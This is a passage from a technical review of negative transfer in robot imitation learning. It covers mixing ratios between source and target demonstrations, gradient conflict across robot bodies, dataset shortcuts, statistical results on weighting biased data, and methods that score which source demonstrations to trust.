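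Lei and colleagues tested these predictions in a toy experiment. They trained a small diffusion model to map three input numbers to two outputs, using about 30 target samples and 3,000 source samples. The target samples covered only part of the target's range. They aligned the two domains in two input dimensions and varied the distance between them in the third. When the domains were far apart, the model nearly memorized the target samples and could not fill the gaps between them. When the distance was zero, its outputs scattered between the two domains. At an intermediate distance, it reproduced the target pattern accurately, even in the part of the range without target samples.

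In this toy problem, the degree of alignment explained about 50 percent of the variation in error, and the mixing ratio explained about 20 percent. When the domains were disjoint or overlapping, changing the ratio made almost no difference. This is a problem for any method that sets a single source weight, because changing the weight cannot add a distinction that the representation lacks. The percentages depend on the ranges the researchers tested. The toy problem also fixes the representation in advance, whereas in a trained robot policy the ratio changes the representation too.

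#### Tests on robot arms

For the three robosuite tasks, Lei and colleagues trained policies at eight mixing ratios from 0 to 1. The best ratio in every setting was between 0.016 and 0.3, so some source data always helped but too much hurt. They measured how closely the two domains' features aligned by the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one set of features into the other. Closer alignment generally went with higher success, with correlations mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. When they added a training term that pushed the two sets of features apart, success fell by 2.5 to 6 points on all three tasks.

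The exception was the setting where only the physics differed, in which closer alignment could come with lower success. On two of the three tasks, policies did worse in this setting than when both physics and appearance differed, which would normally be considered the larger gap. Lei and colleagues explain that the similar images made it harder for the policy to tell which physics applied. When they added an adversarial training term to remove domain information from the features, closer alignment again came with lower success.

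Their explanation does not account for why the policy failed to make good use of the domain information in its own features. A small two-layer network could identify the domain from those features with nearly 100 percent accuracy in every setting, including the one where only the physics differed.

The proposed fix combines two existing techniques. An adversarial discriminator pushes the network toward similar representations of both domains, while a separate label identifies each example's domain. Training omits the label 20 percent of the time, so the policy also learns to act without it. At run time, the policy by default averages two scores, one computed with the target label and one without a label. The labeled score adapts the action to the target domain, and the unlabeled score adds what the domains have in common.

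On a real robot, policies trained on real data alone succeeded in 28 percent of rollouts across the three tasks. With the best of three mixing ratios for each task, plain co-training reached 51 percent, and the combined method, which uses both the discriminator and the label, reached 70 percent. Using only the discriminator or only the label did no better than plain co-training, which fits the idea that a policy needs both alignment and a way to tell the domains apart. Picking the best ratio from the same 30 rollouts per setting inflates the scores for plain co-training and the combined method, but the combined method still did better when averaged over all three ratios, with 54 percent against 39 percent for plain co-training.

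Only one of the nine plain co-training results fell below the real-only baseline, and the gap of one success in 30 is far too small to establish negative transfer. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for the account of how source data help than for the account of how they harm.

Lei and colleagues suggest a search range for teams that want to keep a single ratio. With N target and M source demonstrations, the range is N/(N + M) to √(N/M) when M is more than five times N. For 50 target and 3,000 source demonstrations, that is 0.016 to 0.13. They advise moving the range upward, toward more target weight, when the domain gap is large, but give no formula for how far to move it.

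### Gradients that pull in different directions

Conflicting gradients can also make a policy worse when it is trained on several domains. Each domain's loss has a gradient, and training moves the network's parameters against the sum of these gradients. If two gradients point in partly opposite directions, a step that improves the policy on one robot can make it worse on the other.

Whether a training step hurts the target robot depends on the size of the gradients as well as the angle between them. Suppose the target robot's gradient has length 1, the source robots' combined gradient has length 3, and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.5. The part of their sum that lies along the target's gradient is 1 + 3 × (−0.5) = −0.5. Because this is negative, a small step raises the target's loss. Multiplying the source loss by one third changes this part to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the step lowers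 the target's loss. A lower source weight can therefore protect the target from gradient conflict, but it also reduces the benefit from source data that could have helped.

In *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets*, Abe, Osa and colleagues (2026) looked for such conflicts among 16 simulated walking robots: nine four-legged, six two-legged and one six-legged. They used offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of recorded steps and rewards without further practice. Like behavior cloning, their main algorithm, implicit Q-learning, imitates recorded actions, but it gives more weight to those it estimates are better than usual. Each robot had a million recorded steps, and the shared policy received a description of the body it was controlling.

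With expert data, sharing a policy made almost no difference to the mean return, which was 63.30 for separate policies and 63.35 for the shared one. When 70 percent of the data came from early, unskilled stages of training, the return changed by more than ten points for six robots.

| Robot | Legs | Return when trained alone | Return when trained with all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree A1 | 4 | 14.55 | 27.38 |
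| Unitree Go1 | 4 | 14.46 | 40.05 |
| Unitree Go2 | 4 | 13.76 | 52.39 |
| Badger | 4 | 15.98 | 40.53 |
| Unitree H1 | 2 | 54.47 | 6.00 |
| Unitree G1 | 2 | 78.93 | 0.86 |

This is negative transfer by the strict definition, and it is severe for the two humanoids. It is hard to see in the mean over all 16 robots, which fell only from 39.42 to 37.57. The four robots that gained were all four-legged, the most common kind in the dataset, and all had done poorly when trained alone.

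Abe and colleagues attribute the losses to gradient conflict. Pairs of robots had opposing gradients more often as the share of unskilled data grew and as the researchers added more varied bodies. Robots with similar bodies also tended to have similar gradients, with a correlation of 0.63 across pairs. The link between conflict and harm is weaker. Across all 16 robots, the change in a robot's return has a correlation of only about 0.28 with the average similarity of its gradients to the others'. The correlation is 0.815 among the six robots in the table, but that figure leaves out the ten whose returns barely changed, several of which had the least similar gradients.

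Better evidence comes from an intervention in which the researchers grouped robots by the similarity of their bodies and updated the policy on one group at a time. This raised the mean return on one of the unskilled datasets from 37.57 to 51.98, while random grouping raised it only to 38.73. Part of the gain came from making more updates, but the ungrouped method still reached only 44.20 when it made equally many. PCGrad, a rival method that directly removes the conflicting part of each gradient, improved returns on the unskilled data by only 7 percent on average, compared with 34 percent for grouping. This suggests that conflict between gradients is not the whole problem.

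It is unclear how much of this carries over to imitation from good demonstrations. Grouping also raised the return of a shared behavior-cloning policy, from 30.52 to 42.99 on one of the unskilled datasets, so interference is not limited to reinforcement learning. But sharing did no harm when all the data came from experts, which is closer to the usual situation in imitation learning. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) likewise reports no significant penalty from training one large model on several robot bodies together rather than on each dataset separately. Different bodies alone do not seem to cause serious conflict.

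### Shortcuts from fragmented datasets

The last problem arises when the domain predicts the task. If every demonstration from one camera position shows a robot picking up a can, and every demonstration from another shows it moving a spoon, the policy can choose the task from the camera angle and ignore the instruction. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo et al., 2025) reports this behavior in three large policies trained on Open X-Embodiment. In a simulated scene, the researchers told each policy to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one part of the collection. All three consistently tried to pick up a can of Coke, a task found only in another part.

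Open X-Embodiment is prone to this because it combines datasets that different laboratories recorded separately. Each one has little variety in its scenes and camera views, and there is little overlap between them. Xing and colleagues measured the resulting correlation with normalized mutual information, which is 0 when two quantities are unrelated and 1 when each fully determines the other. For two datasets of equal weight with no tasks or viewpoints in common, the value for task and viewpoint is

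4 / (C + 4),

where C is the total entropy, in bits, of the tasks and viewpoints within the two datasets. With a single task and a single viewpoint in each dataset, C is zero and the result is 1, so the viewpoint reveals the task completely. With four equally likely tasks and four equally likely viewpoints in each, every one of the four entropies is 2 bits, C is 8 and the result is one third.

Variety within each dataset therefore makes the shortcut less useful but does not remove it. Even in the second case, the policy can use the viewpoint to identify which dataset a scene belongs to and rule out half of the tasks. Sharing viewpoints between the datasets weakens the cue, and removes it if the shared viewpoints are equally common in both.

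The researchers tested this in simulation with a diffusion policy and two models that also take language instructions. The training data paired one range of camera views with one set of object positions and a second range with a second set, and the test swapped the pairs. When the views had little variety and the two ranges were far apart, the models relied entirely on the shortcut and never succeeded on the swapped pairs. All three models had some success when the views within each dataset were more varied or the two ranges were closer together. But when the researchers raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten and gave each task its own viewpoint, one model's success on the swapped pairs fell to zero.

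The same failure occurred on a real arm. After fine-tuning on two tasks filmed from different viewpoints, π0, a large pretrained policy, succeeded in only 20 percent of rollouts when the viewpoints were swapped, and it often did the wrong task. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, eliminated the wrong-task behavior and raised success to 75 percent. Generating artificial images of each task from the other viewpoint, without new demonstrations, raised success from 20 to 55 percent. These tests show poor generalization, but they don't establish negative transfer because none includes a policy trained on one dataset alone for comparison.

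These results are compatible with Lei and colleagues' finding that a policy needs information about which domain it is in. In the robosuite experiments, each policy learned the same task in both domains, so this information could only affect how it moved. In a fragmented collection, the domain also predicts which task to do, so a policy that relies on it can perform the wrong task. A domain label is therefore safest when both domains cover the same tasks.

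Collecting demonstrations that connect the domains breaks the link between viewpoint and task, whereas lowering the weight of one dataset does not, because each viewpoint in the remaining data still goes with its own tasks. *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (2026) tested a related approach, using demonstrations in which different robots do matching tasks in similar scenes. Without changing the learning algorithm, this raised the average success rate by 19 percent in simulation and 22.5 percent on real robots, compared with standard training on large open collections such as Open X-Embodiment.

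## When weighting can guarantee that source data does no harm

Giving source data less weight limits the damage from several kinds of mismatch, so a learner that always chose the right weight might avoid negative transfer altogether. Whether it can do so depends on how much it knows about how the source and target domains differ. This holds even in the simplest estimation problem, where the learner estimates a single number.

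### A model that can be solved by hand

Suppose the target robot needs a command of size θ. The learner has n = 20 target samples that scatter around θ with variance 1, and their average is x̄. It also has m = 500 source samples with the same variance, but they scatter around θ + b, where the offset b is 0.5. Their average is ȳ. Minimizing the co-training loss with squared error and a mixing ratio of w gives the estimate

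(1 − λ) × x̄ + λ × ȳ,

where λ = 1 − w is the total source weight. The target average has variance 1/n, the source average has variance 1/m, and the offset shifts the estimate by λb. The expected squared error is therefore

E(λ) = (1 − λ)²/n + λ²(1/m + b²).

With target data only, λ is 0 and the error is 1/20 = 0.050. Pooling all 520 samples makes λ about 0.96 and raises the error to 0.233. The error is smallest at

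λ* = (1/n) / (1/n + 1/m + b²) = 0.05 / 0.302 ≈ 0.17,

where it is 0.042. Since λ* is positive for every finite offset, the best weight always improves on target-only estimation. It doesn't have to be exact either, because any source weight between 0 and 2λ*, here about 0.33, beats target data alone.

Weighting can at best halve the error of the better dataset, because the best weighted average has error AB/(A + B), where A is the error of the target average and B is the error of the source average. A learner that knew the offset's sign as well as its size could instead subtract it from every source sample, which would reduce the error to 1/520, or about 0.002. Correcting source actions, as Lee and colleagues did with their robot arms, has this advantage over reducing their weight.

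### Estimating the offset

In practice, the learner has to estimate the offset from the same data. The obvious estimate, ȳ − x̄, has a standard error of √(1/20 + 1/500) ≈ 0.23, so an offset of 0.5 is only about 2.2 standard errors from zero. More source data would barely help, because even an infinite source sample would leave a standard error of 0.22.

This uncertainty matters most when the choice between pooling and target-only estimation is close. Pooling is better exactly when b² is below 1/n + 1/m, that is, when the offset is smaller than one standard error of its estimate. *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (Oberst et al., 2022) uses the term "bias threshold" for the largest bias at which a method still improves on the unbiased data alone. For pooling, this threshold is one standard error, which is too small for the data to reliably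 distinguish from zero.

Two adaptive rules show the effect. The first estimates b² as (ȳ − x̄)² − 1/n − 1/m, or as zero if that is negative, and substitutes the estimate into the formula for λ*. The second tests for an offset at the 5 percent level, then uses only the target data if it detects one and pools the samples otherwise. For normally distributed samples, the expected squared errors are as follows.

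| Rule | No offset | Offset 0.5 | Offset 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target-only | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Pooling | 0.002 | 0.233 | 0.926 |
| Best weight, size of offset known | 0.002 | 0.042 | 0.048 |
| Weight from the estimated offset | 0.018 | 0.073 | 0.059 |
| Pool unless a test detects an offset | 0.015 | 0.120 | 0.054 |

Both adaptive rules do much better than target-only estimation when the domains match, but worse at an offset of 0.5, where the test misses the offset 41 percent of the time. At an offset of 1, the mismatch is easy to detect, so the harm is small. Adaptive weighting therefore does the most harm when the mismatch is moderate.

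Chen, Owen and Shi (2013), in *Data enriched linear regression*, found a similar pattern when they simulated estimating a mean from a small target sample and a larger, biased one. Their adaptive methods helped when the bias was small, but using the target sample alone was best when the bias was large.

### Why no rule is always safe in one dimension

If the samples are normal and the offset b can be any number, any rule that is more accurate than the target average for some values of θ and b is less accurate for others.

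Suppose, for contradiction, that such a rule exists and beats the target average when the target mean is θ₀ and the offset is b₀. Fix the true source mean at c = θ₀ + b₀. The distribution of the source sample then depends on c but not on θ, so averaging the rule's estimate over all the source samples that c could produce gives a new rule that uses only the target sample and the constant c. Averaging out independent noise never increases expected squared error, so the new rule is at least as good as the target average for every θ and better at θ₀. This contradicts the classical theorem that the average of a normal sample is admissible in one dimension, meaning that no other rule based on that sample is at least as good for every θ and better for some θ.

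An engineer can get around the theorem with outside knowledge about the offset. If the offset is known to be at most 1, every fixed source weight up to 2 × 0.05/1.052 ≈ 0.095 is safe. Weights this small give up most of the benefit of the source data, though. A weight of 0.048, the best choice for an offset of 1, lowers the error only from 0.050 to 0.045 even when the domains match perfectly.

### Estimating several quantities at once

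The result changes when a learner estimates at least three quantities and cares about their total squared error. James and Stein proved in 1961 that one can then always improve on the sample averages by shrinking them toward a fixed point. Green and Strawderman (1991) used a biased estimate as that point, as Rosenman, Dominici and Miratrix (2023), in *Empirical Bayes Double Shrinkage for Combining Biased and Unbiased Causal Estimates*, explain. If x̄ and ȳ are now lists of d averages, the source weight is

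λ = (d − 2) / (n × ‖x̄ − ȳ‖²), up to a maximum of 1,

where ‖x̄ − ȳ‖² is the sum of the squared differences. The further apart the two sets of averages are, the less the source counts.

To see why this is safe, hold the source sample fixed. Its averages are then just a fixed point, and the James–Stein theorem applies to shrinkage toward any fixed point. Since the improvement holds for every possible source sample, it also holds on average over them. The argument assumes nothing about where the source sample came from, except that it is independent of the target sample. Without the cap on λ, which only lowers the error further, the expected total error is

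d/n − ((d − 2)²/n²) × (the expected value of 1/‖x̄ − ȳ‖²),

which is always below the target-only error of d/n.

For ten quantities, each with 20 target samples, 500 source samples and an offset of 0.5, target-only estimation has a total error of 0.500, this rule has 0.443, and the best common weight, chosen knowing the size of the offset, has 0.417. The extra dimensions help because all ten quantities share a single weight, and ten differences give a much more reliable estimate of how far apart the domains are than one does.

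The guarantee covers only the total error, so the error for an individual quantity can still rise. Suppose nine of the ten quantities have no offset and the tenth has an offset of 1. The total error falls from 0.500 to 0.381, and the error for each of the nine matching quantities falls from 0.050 to 0.027, but the error for the tenth rises from 0.050 to 0.138. If the tenth quantity is the height at which a gripper closes, the robot may fail more often even though its total error is lower.

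The James–Stein guarantee holds partly because its baseline, the sample averages, can be improved without any source data. In three or more dimensions, the sample averages are not admissible, and shrinking them toward zero would improve them. If the target-only baseline is admissible, the averaging argument from the previous section works in any number of dimensions, and no rule can use the source to do better than the baseline in some cases and never do worse.

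Later work adapts the idea to more realistic data. Rosenman and colleagues describe versions that account for target averages with different variances and still always improve on the target data alone. For linear regression, Chen and colleagues proved that some of their weighted estimates always beat the target-only fit, however large the bias, if there are at least five coefficients and enough target data to estimate the noise. However, Akai notes that the original James–Stein estimator improves much on the sample averages only in a limited range of cases, which here are those where source and target are close.

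### A bound for weighted training data

A robot policy is too complicated for an exact formula of this kind, so learning theory provides upper bounds on its loss instead. The bound most relevant to adaptive weighting is in *Best-Effort Adaptation* (Awasthi, Cortes and Mohri, 2023). It covers a learner that has a moderate amount of labeled target data and much more labeled source data, and that gives each example its own weight.

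The bound measures mismatch by the labeled discrepancy,

dis(T, S) = the largest value of L_T(h) − L_S(h) over all predictors h in the class,

where L_T and L_S are the expected losses in the target and source domains. Two domains can look very different and still have a small discrepancy, provided that no predictor in the class does much worse in the target domain than in the source domain.

Let qᵢ be the weight of example i and ℓᵢ(h) its loss, which must lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the weights sum to one, with a total of λ on the source. If the weights are fixed in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor h in the class satisfies

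L_T(h) ≤ Σ qᵢℓᵢ(h) + λ × dis(T, S) + 2R_q + ‖q‖₂ × √(ln(1/δ)/2).

The first term is the weighted training loss. The second is a penalty for using source data, which grows with both the source weight and the discrepancy. R_q is the weighted Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the class of predictors can fit random noise. The last term accounts for the chance of an unrepresentative sample. It depends on how evenly the weight is spread, since ‖q‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Awasthi and colleagues interpret 1/‖q‖₂² as an effective sample size.

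With 20 target and 500 source examples, training on the target alone gives an effective sample size of 20. Moving half the weight to the source, spread evenly, raises it to about 77. At 95 percent confidence, the last term of the bound falls from 0.27 to 0.14, while the second term rises from zero to half the discrepancy. Ignoring the other two terms, this lowers the bound if the discrepancy is below about 0.27.

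A bound that has to hold for every predictor must include the discrepancy term, because Awasthi and colleagues prove that some predictor in the class comes close to incurring all of it. They also note that adaptation is generally impossible when the source labels are vastly different from the target labels. This is the case when the source arm needs very different commands from the target arm.

#### When the learner chooses the weights

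Adaptive weighting sets the weights from the data, so its bound must hold for all the weights it might choose. The version of the bound that does this adds several penalties for moving away from a reference set of weights, p⁰. The natural reference puts equal weight on every target example and none on the source. One penalty is six times the total absolute change in the weights. Moving a share λ of the weight from target to source changes the weights by 2λ in total, so this penalty is 12λ. Because the loss can never exceed 1, the bound is uninformative once the source weight reaches one twelfth.

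With these constants, the penalties for moving weight to the source are always larger than anything the other terms can save. Minimizing the bound literally would therefore return the target-only weights. The practical algorithm replaces the constants with adjustable coefficients and minimizes

Σ qᵢ(ℓᵢ(h) + dᵢ) + c₁‖q − p⁰‖₁ + c₂‖q‖₂² + c₃ × (largest weight) × ‖h‖²

over the predictor and the weights together, where dᵢ is the discrepancy for source examples and zero for target examples. Awasthi and colleagues chose the coefficients by cross-validation on labeled target data. The theory thus supplies the form of the objective, which Zhang and colleagues adapted to diffusion policies, but the numerical guarantee does not carry over to the tuned algorithm.

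The algorithm can still work well. In one simulation, 10 percent of the 1,000 source examples were noise. The algorithm put most of its weight on the clean examples and did well even with little target data. Giving all source examples the same weight worked poorly because it could not separate the two groups. Fine-tuning a whole image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, gave 90.2 percent accuracy with target data alone and 92.3 percent with weighted source data.

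Even an informative bound would not rule out negative transfer. It limits the co-trained policy's loss, but negative transfer occurs when that loss exceeds the target-only policy's actual loss, which may be well below its own bound. The co-trained policy can therefore have the higher loss even if its upper bound is smaller.

### Finding useful sources without help

Source data can be useful even when the discrepancy between source and target is large. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, give an example in which a learner has to find a cutoff on a line. The true cutoff is 0.5, target examples are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and source examples are spread evenly from 0 to 2. Any cutoff's target error is at most twice its source error, so with enough source data the learner can find the target cutoff to any desired precision. A bound based on discrepancy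 doesn't show this. Some cutoffs have error rates that differ by 0.25 between the domains, so the bound includes a penalty that no amount of source data removes.

They replace the discrepancy with a transfer exponent, ρ. A classifier's excess error is its error minus that of the best classifier in the class. The source has transfer exponent ρ if every classifier's target excess error is at most a constant times its source excess error raised to the power 1/ρ. In the cutoff example, ρ is 1. When both domains share the same best classifier, n source examples are roughly as useful as n^(1/ρ) target examples. If ρ is 2, for instance, 10,000 source examples are about as useful as 100 target examples.

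#### One source

A learner with one source can adapt without knowing how the domains are related. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2024), in *Help Me Help You*, describe a general procedure for doing this. It forms one set of predictors that the target data cannot rule out and another that the source data cannot rule out. If the sets overlap, it returns a predictor from the overlap. Otherwise, it returns the predictor in the target set that does best on the source data. Since the answer always comes from the target set, a misleading source can do only limited damage.

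The paper describes this as avoiding negative transfer. Despite appearances, this is compatible with the one-dimensional theorem, because the guarantee concerns the rate at which error falls as data accumulate and ignores constant factors. In the example with a single mean, a simplified version of the procedure takes a 95 percent interval around the target average and returns the point in it closest to the source average. If the source is far away, that point is always an edge of the interval, and the expected squared error is (1 + 1.96²)/n. For n = 20 this is 0.242, almost five times the target-only error of 0.050. Both errors shrink in proportion to 1/n, so the rates are equal, but a robotics team with 20 demonstrations would see clear negative transfer.

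Several familiar methods lack even this guarantee:

- Pooling fails when the source labels are wrong for the target and outnumber the target labels.
- Fine-tuning, modeled as choosing the best target predictor among those that do well on the source, fails if all of those are bad in the target domain.
- Validation, which trains one predictor on each dataset and uses held-out target data to choose between them, is limited by the size of the held-out set. With 20 held-out examples and an error rate near 50 percent, the standard error is 11 points, so the test can easily reject a source-trained predictor that is slightly better.

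A modified validation rule keeps the source-trained predictor unless its validation error exceeds the target-trained predictor's by more than a set margin. This rule achieves the better of the two rates obtained by training on source data alone or target data alone.

Hanneke and Kpotufe also show when two datasets together can be much better than either alone. With a convex loss and a convex class of predictors, as in linear regression, combining them never gives a better rate than the better dataset alone, which matches the factor of two in the weighted average. Larger gains are possible in other problems. Suppose the source data fit two classifiers equally well, one based on an object's shape and the other on the background color. A few target examples can rule out the second, and the plentiful source data can then make the first precise. Neural networks are not a convex class, so robot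 policies may benefit in this way, but the theorem does not show that they do.

#### Many sources

The problem is harder with many small sources of unknown quality. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) considers the easier case where all the sources share the target's best classifier. Even then, if there are enough sources and each provides few enough examples, no learner can guarantee a better rate than it would get from the target data alone. But a learner that is also given a ranking of the sources by their closeness to the target can reach any desired accuracy, given enough sources.

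The difficulty is that a poor source occasionally produces, by chance, a small dataset that looks just like one from a good source but with the wrong label. If poor sources greatly outnumber good ones, these misleading datasets outweigh the real evidence. A ranking of the sources helps because the learner only has to decide how far down the list to go. With N sources and the target, it compares N + 1 combinations of datasets instead of more than 2ᴺ. When the labels have little noise, simple pooling is close to optimal even without a ranking.

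The original proof applies only when the number of examples per source is limited. *When More Data Doesn't Help* (Hanneke and Xu, 2026) proves that larger datasets do not solve the problem. Its result holds for any number of examples per source, n, but requires at least n to the power nβ/(1 − β) sources, where β runs from 0 for the noisiest labels to 1 for the cleanest. At β = 0.5 this is nⁿ, or 3,125 sources with five examples each and ten billion with ten. It is still unknown whether a learner can adapt when there are far fewer sources.

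Robot learners usually have a handful of large sources, so these theorems do not rule out useful adaptation to them. Weighting each demonstration separately is closer to the difficult case, because each demonstration then acts as a tiny source. But the theorems assume that the learner has no information about a source except its examples. Robotics teams often know which simulator or robot produced a demonstration, which can provide a rough ranking.

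The theorems also limit the benefit of source data, but they do not make harm inevitable. A learner can always match target-only performance by ignoring every source. In these settings, however, it can't ignore the bad sources and still be sure of benefiting from the good ones.

### What the bounds leave out in control

These bounds cover prediction error averaged over the states that the target demonstrator visits, which is what the loss L_T measures. They leave out how errors compound when a robot acts on its predictions. For a task of T = 100 steps, the earlier bound of T²ε mistakes is informative only when ε, the error rate per step, is below 0.01, since 100 steps cannot contain more than 100 mistakes. Reducing just the last term of the fixed-weight bound to 0.01 would take an effective sample size of about 15,000.

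Robot data also violate the theory's assumption that examples are independent, because successive time steps in a demonstration are nearly identical. Twenty demonstrations of 200 steps provide 4,000 training examples. But for some questions, such as how operators usually approach an object, they may provide little more evidence than 20 independent examples. An effective sample size computed from the weights on individual time steps would therefore be far too high.

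A more basic problem is that a bound on the loss in the demonstrator's states leaves out recovery from mistakes. Wei and colleagues suggest that source data help mainly by covering states that the target demonstrations missed, and the bound does not measure that benefit. Nor does it measure the harm from source data that teach the wrong recovery, such as a correction that works in the simulator but makes the real arm overshoot. The bound also counts errors of the same size equally, although a small error while closing the gripper can ruin a task and a larger one on the way to the object may not matter.

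Diffusion policies depart from the assumptions in another way, because their loss has no upper limit. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound was developed for settings that do not describe such policies well.

### Whether loss weights change what a network learns

All of this assumes that changing an example's weight changes the trained policy. The weighted average must change with the weights because one number cannot match both datasets. But a large neural network may be able to fit every training example, and then the weights can stop mattering. If every loss ℓᵢ is zero, the weighted sum Σ qᵢℓᵢ is zero for any positive weights qᵢ.

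Byrd and Lipton reported this effect in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018). They trained several kinds of networks with weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a strong influence early in training, but after enough passes through the data, most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, restored part of the weights' influence, but dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, did not.

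A very small model shows how this can happen. Suppose a network can set its output f for one training example without affecting the others. The recorded action is a, the example's weight is q, and f starts at zero. Gradient descent on q(f − a)² in small steps gives, after training time t,

f = a × (1 − e^(−2qt)).

An example with a weight of 0.1 takes ten times as long to learn as one with a weight of 1, but the network eventually fits both. The weight sets the speed of learning and not the final answer. Adding an L2 penalty of κf² changes the final answer to

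f = a × q/(q + κ).

With κ = 0.1, an example with a weight of 1 ends at 0.91a and one with a weight of 0.1 ends at 0.5a. With κ = 0.001, both end within 1 percent of a. So the same weights can have a large or a negligible effect, depending on the regularization. Byrd and Lipton found this troubling because it is unclear how to choose the regularization for a given set of weights.

Later work explained the finding and narrowed its scope. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) analyzed it through the margin, the distance between the training examples and a classifier's decision boundary. When many boundaries separate the training data perfectly, gradient descent tends toward one with a wide margin, whatever the weights. The analysis also covers weights learned along with the model, as in many adaptive methods. *A Short Survey on Importance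 Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) adds that after a finite number of training steps, the weights can still affect how well a network generalizes, through the margin and the balance between source and target.

Diffusion policies predict continuous actions, so the results on margins do not apply directly, but the weights could lose their effect for a similar reason. If every camera image in the training data is unique, each comes with a single recorded action sequence. A sufficiently flexible network could memorize which sequence goes with each image and use it to compute exactly what noise was added. Its loss would then be zero on every example, however the examples were weighted.

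Weights keep their effect when the network represents source and target images identically, which is Lei and colleagues' overlapping regime. Real policies probably fall between this extreme and the one where weights lose their effect. In Lei and colleagues' robot-arm experiments, the mixing ratio clearly affected success, so the weights still had an effect at the end of training. That effect might still fade with longer training or a larger network. One could test this by training policies at two mixing ratios and checking whether the difference between them shrinks as training continues.

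Giving a demonstration a weight of exactly zero avoids this uncertainty because it permanently removes the demonstration from the training data, whereas a small positive weight may only delay its influence.

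## How methods decide which source demonstrations to trust

A method needs evidence about which source demonstrations will help before it can remove any or lower their weight. Researchers have used five kinds of evidence, most of which require something besides the source demonstrations.

| Signal | Unit that gets a weight | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: whether the target robot can reproduce the motion | Demonstration or single step | Practice in the target environment |
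| Similarity to target data | Single step or short segment | A few target demonstrations |
| Influence on the results of rollouts | Demonstration | Scored rollouts of a trained policy |
| Excess loss: how far a policy lags behind a reference policy | Dataset | A reference policy trained on all the datasets |
| The learner's ability to copy the teacher | Single state | A reward |

A single weight for a whole dataset is estimated from thousands of recorded steps, but it treats the good and bad demonstrations in that dataset alike. Weighting each step separately lets a method keep the useful part of an otherwise unsuitable demonstration, but the estimates are much noisier because each one draws on less data.

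### Whether the target robot can reproduce the motion

*Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations* (Cao, 2022) describes a robot arm that has to put a book on a shelf without hitting the books already there. An arm with seven working joints can go around them. The target arm has only three working joints and moves in a single plane, so it has to go over them. A feasibility score should give a high weight to demonstrations that go over the books and a low weight to those that go around.

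Cao and Dorsa Sadigh proposed a first version of this score in 2021. It uses an inverse dynamics model, a network that predicts which action takes the robot from one state to the next, trained on random motions of the target robot. The target robot starts in the first state of a demonstration, and the model chooses actions to follow the demonstrated path. If F is the average distance between the two paths, the score is

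w = 1 − (F − d_min) / (d_max − d_min),

limited to the range from 0 to 1. The lower threshold, d_min, allows for the model's own errors, and d_max sets the largest deviation to tolerate. With thresholds of 1 and 5 cm, a path that is off by 2 cm on average scores 0.75.

Random motions rarely resemble skilled ones, so the model can be wrong in the states that matter most. Cao's later score uses practice instead. A policy learns by reinforcement learning in the target environment, where its reward is higher the closer it stays to the demonstrated states. The score is then

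w = exp(−(D − D_min) / σ),

where D is the total distance from the demonstrated path, with later steps discounted, D_min is the smallest D among all the demonstrations, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls.

In a test with the simulated walker Walker2d, 100 demonstrations came from bodies whose foot friction was fairly close to the target's, and 1,000 came from bodies with far less friction. The return was 261 with unweighted imitation and 227 with the inverse-dynamics score, while the practice-based score reached 3,144, about the same as the demonstrators. On Hopper, the inverse-dynamics score did considerably worse than no weighting (1,916 versus 3,010), and the practice-based score reached 3,330.

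These results do not show whether using the source data works better than using target data alone. The simulated walkers had no target demonstrations. The shelf task had five from the three-joint arm and 43 from the seven-joint arm, but Cao compared only methods that used all 48.

The practice-based score can mislead in two ways. Because it measures D relative to D_min, the best demonstration always scores 1, even if the robot can reproduce none of them. The score also discounts later steps. Cao used a factor of 0.9 per step, so all the steps after the 50th together carry about 0.5 percent of the total weight, and a demonstration that becomes impossible near the end can score almost as well as a feasible one.

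Feasible demonstrations can still be poor. If a three-joint arm demonstrates for a seven-joint arm, the learner may be able to copy every motion and still miss a much better route. Cao acknowledges that the method does not filter out such demonstrations, which would take a separate measure of skill. Cao, Wang and Sadigh (2022) learned such a measure from rated source demonstrations in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Adversarial Confidence Transfer*, but used it to reweight imperfect target demonstrations.

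#### A score for each step

Qiu and colleagues found that both of these feasibility scores did worse than unweighted imitation when the demonstrators moved in different styles. They argue that the practice-based score failed because it uses a single policy, which cannot follow several styles at once and so makes feasible demonstrations look infeasible. Cao had avoided this problem by training a separate policy for each demonstrator, which is possible only if each demonstration is labeled with the demonstrator who recorded it.

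Their transferability score does not need those labels. The method first groups demonstrations with similar motions, then trains a GAIL policy and discriminator on each group. The score of a demonstrated step from state s to state s′ is the discriminator's estimate D(s, s′) of the probability that the step came from the learner's policy. For an ideal discriminator,

D = p_policy / (p_policy + p_demo),

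where the two terms are the probabilities of that step under the policy and in the demonstrations. A step that the policy makes as often as the demonstrators do scores one half, and a step that it never makes scores zero. The final learner samples steps in proportion to their scores. This is the score that kept Hopper's return steady as weak-gravity demonstrations flooded the dataset.

A low score can also mean that the policy hasn't yet learned a motion the robot can perform. Because the sampling probabilities always sum to one, the final learner trains on the demonstrations even if all of them are infeasible.

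### How closely the source resembles the target

Practicing on a real robot is slow and can be dangerous. A team with a few target demonstrations can instead look for source data that resemble them. This approach, called retrieval, usually compresses each state-action pair into a short list of numbers, keeps the source pairs closest to any target pair, and trains on the retrieved and target data together. BEACON also uses a nearest-neighbor score.

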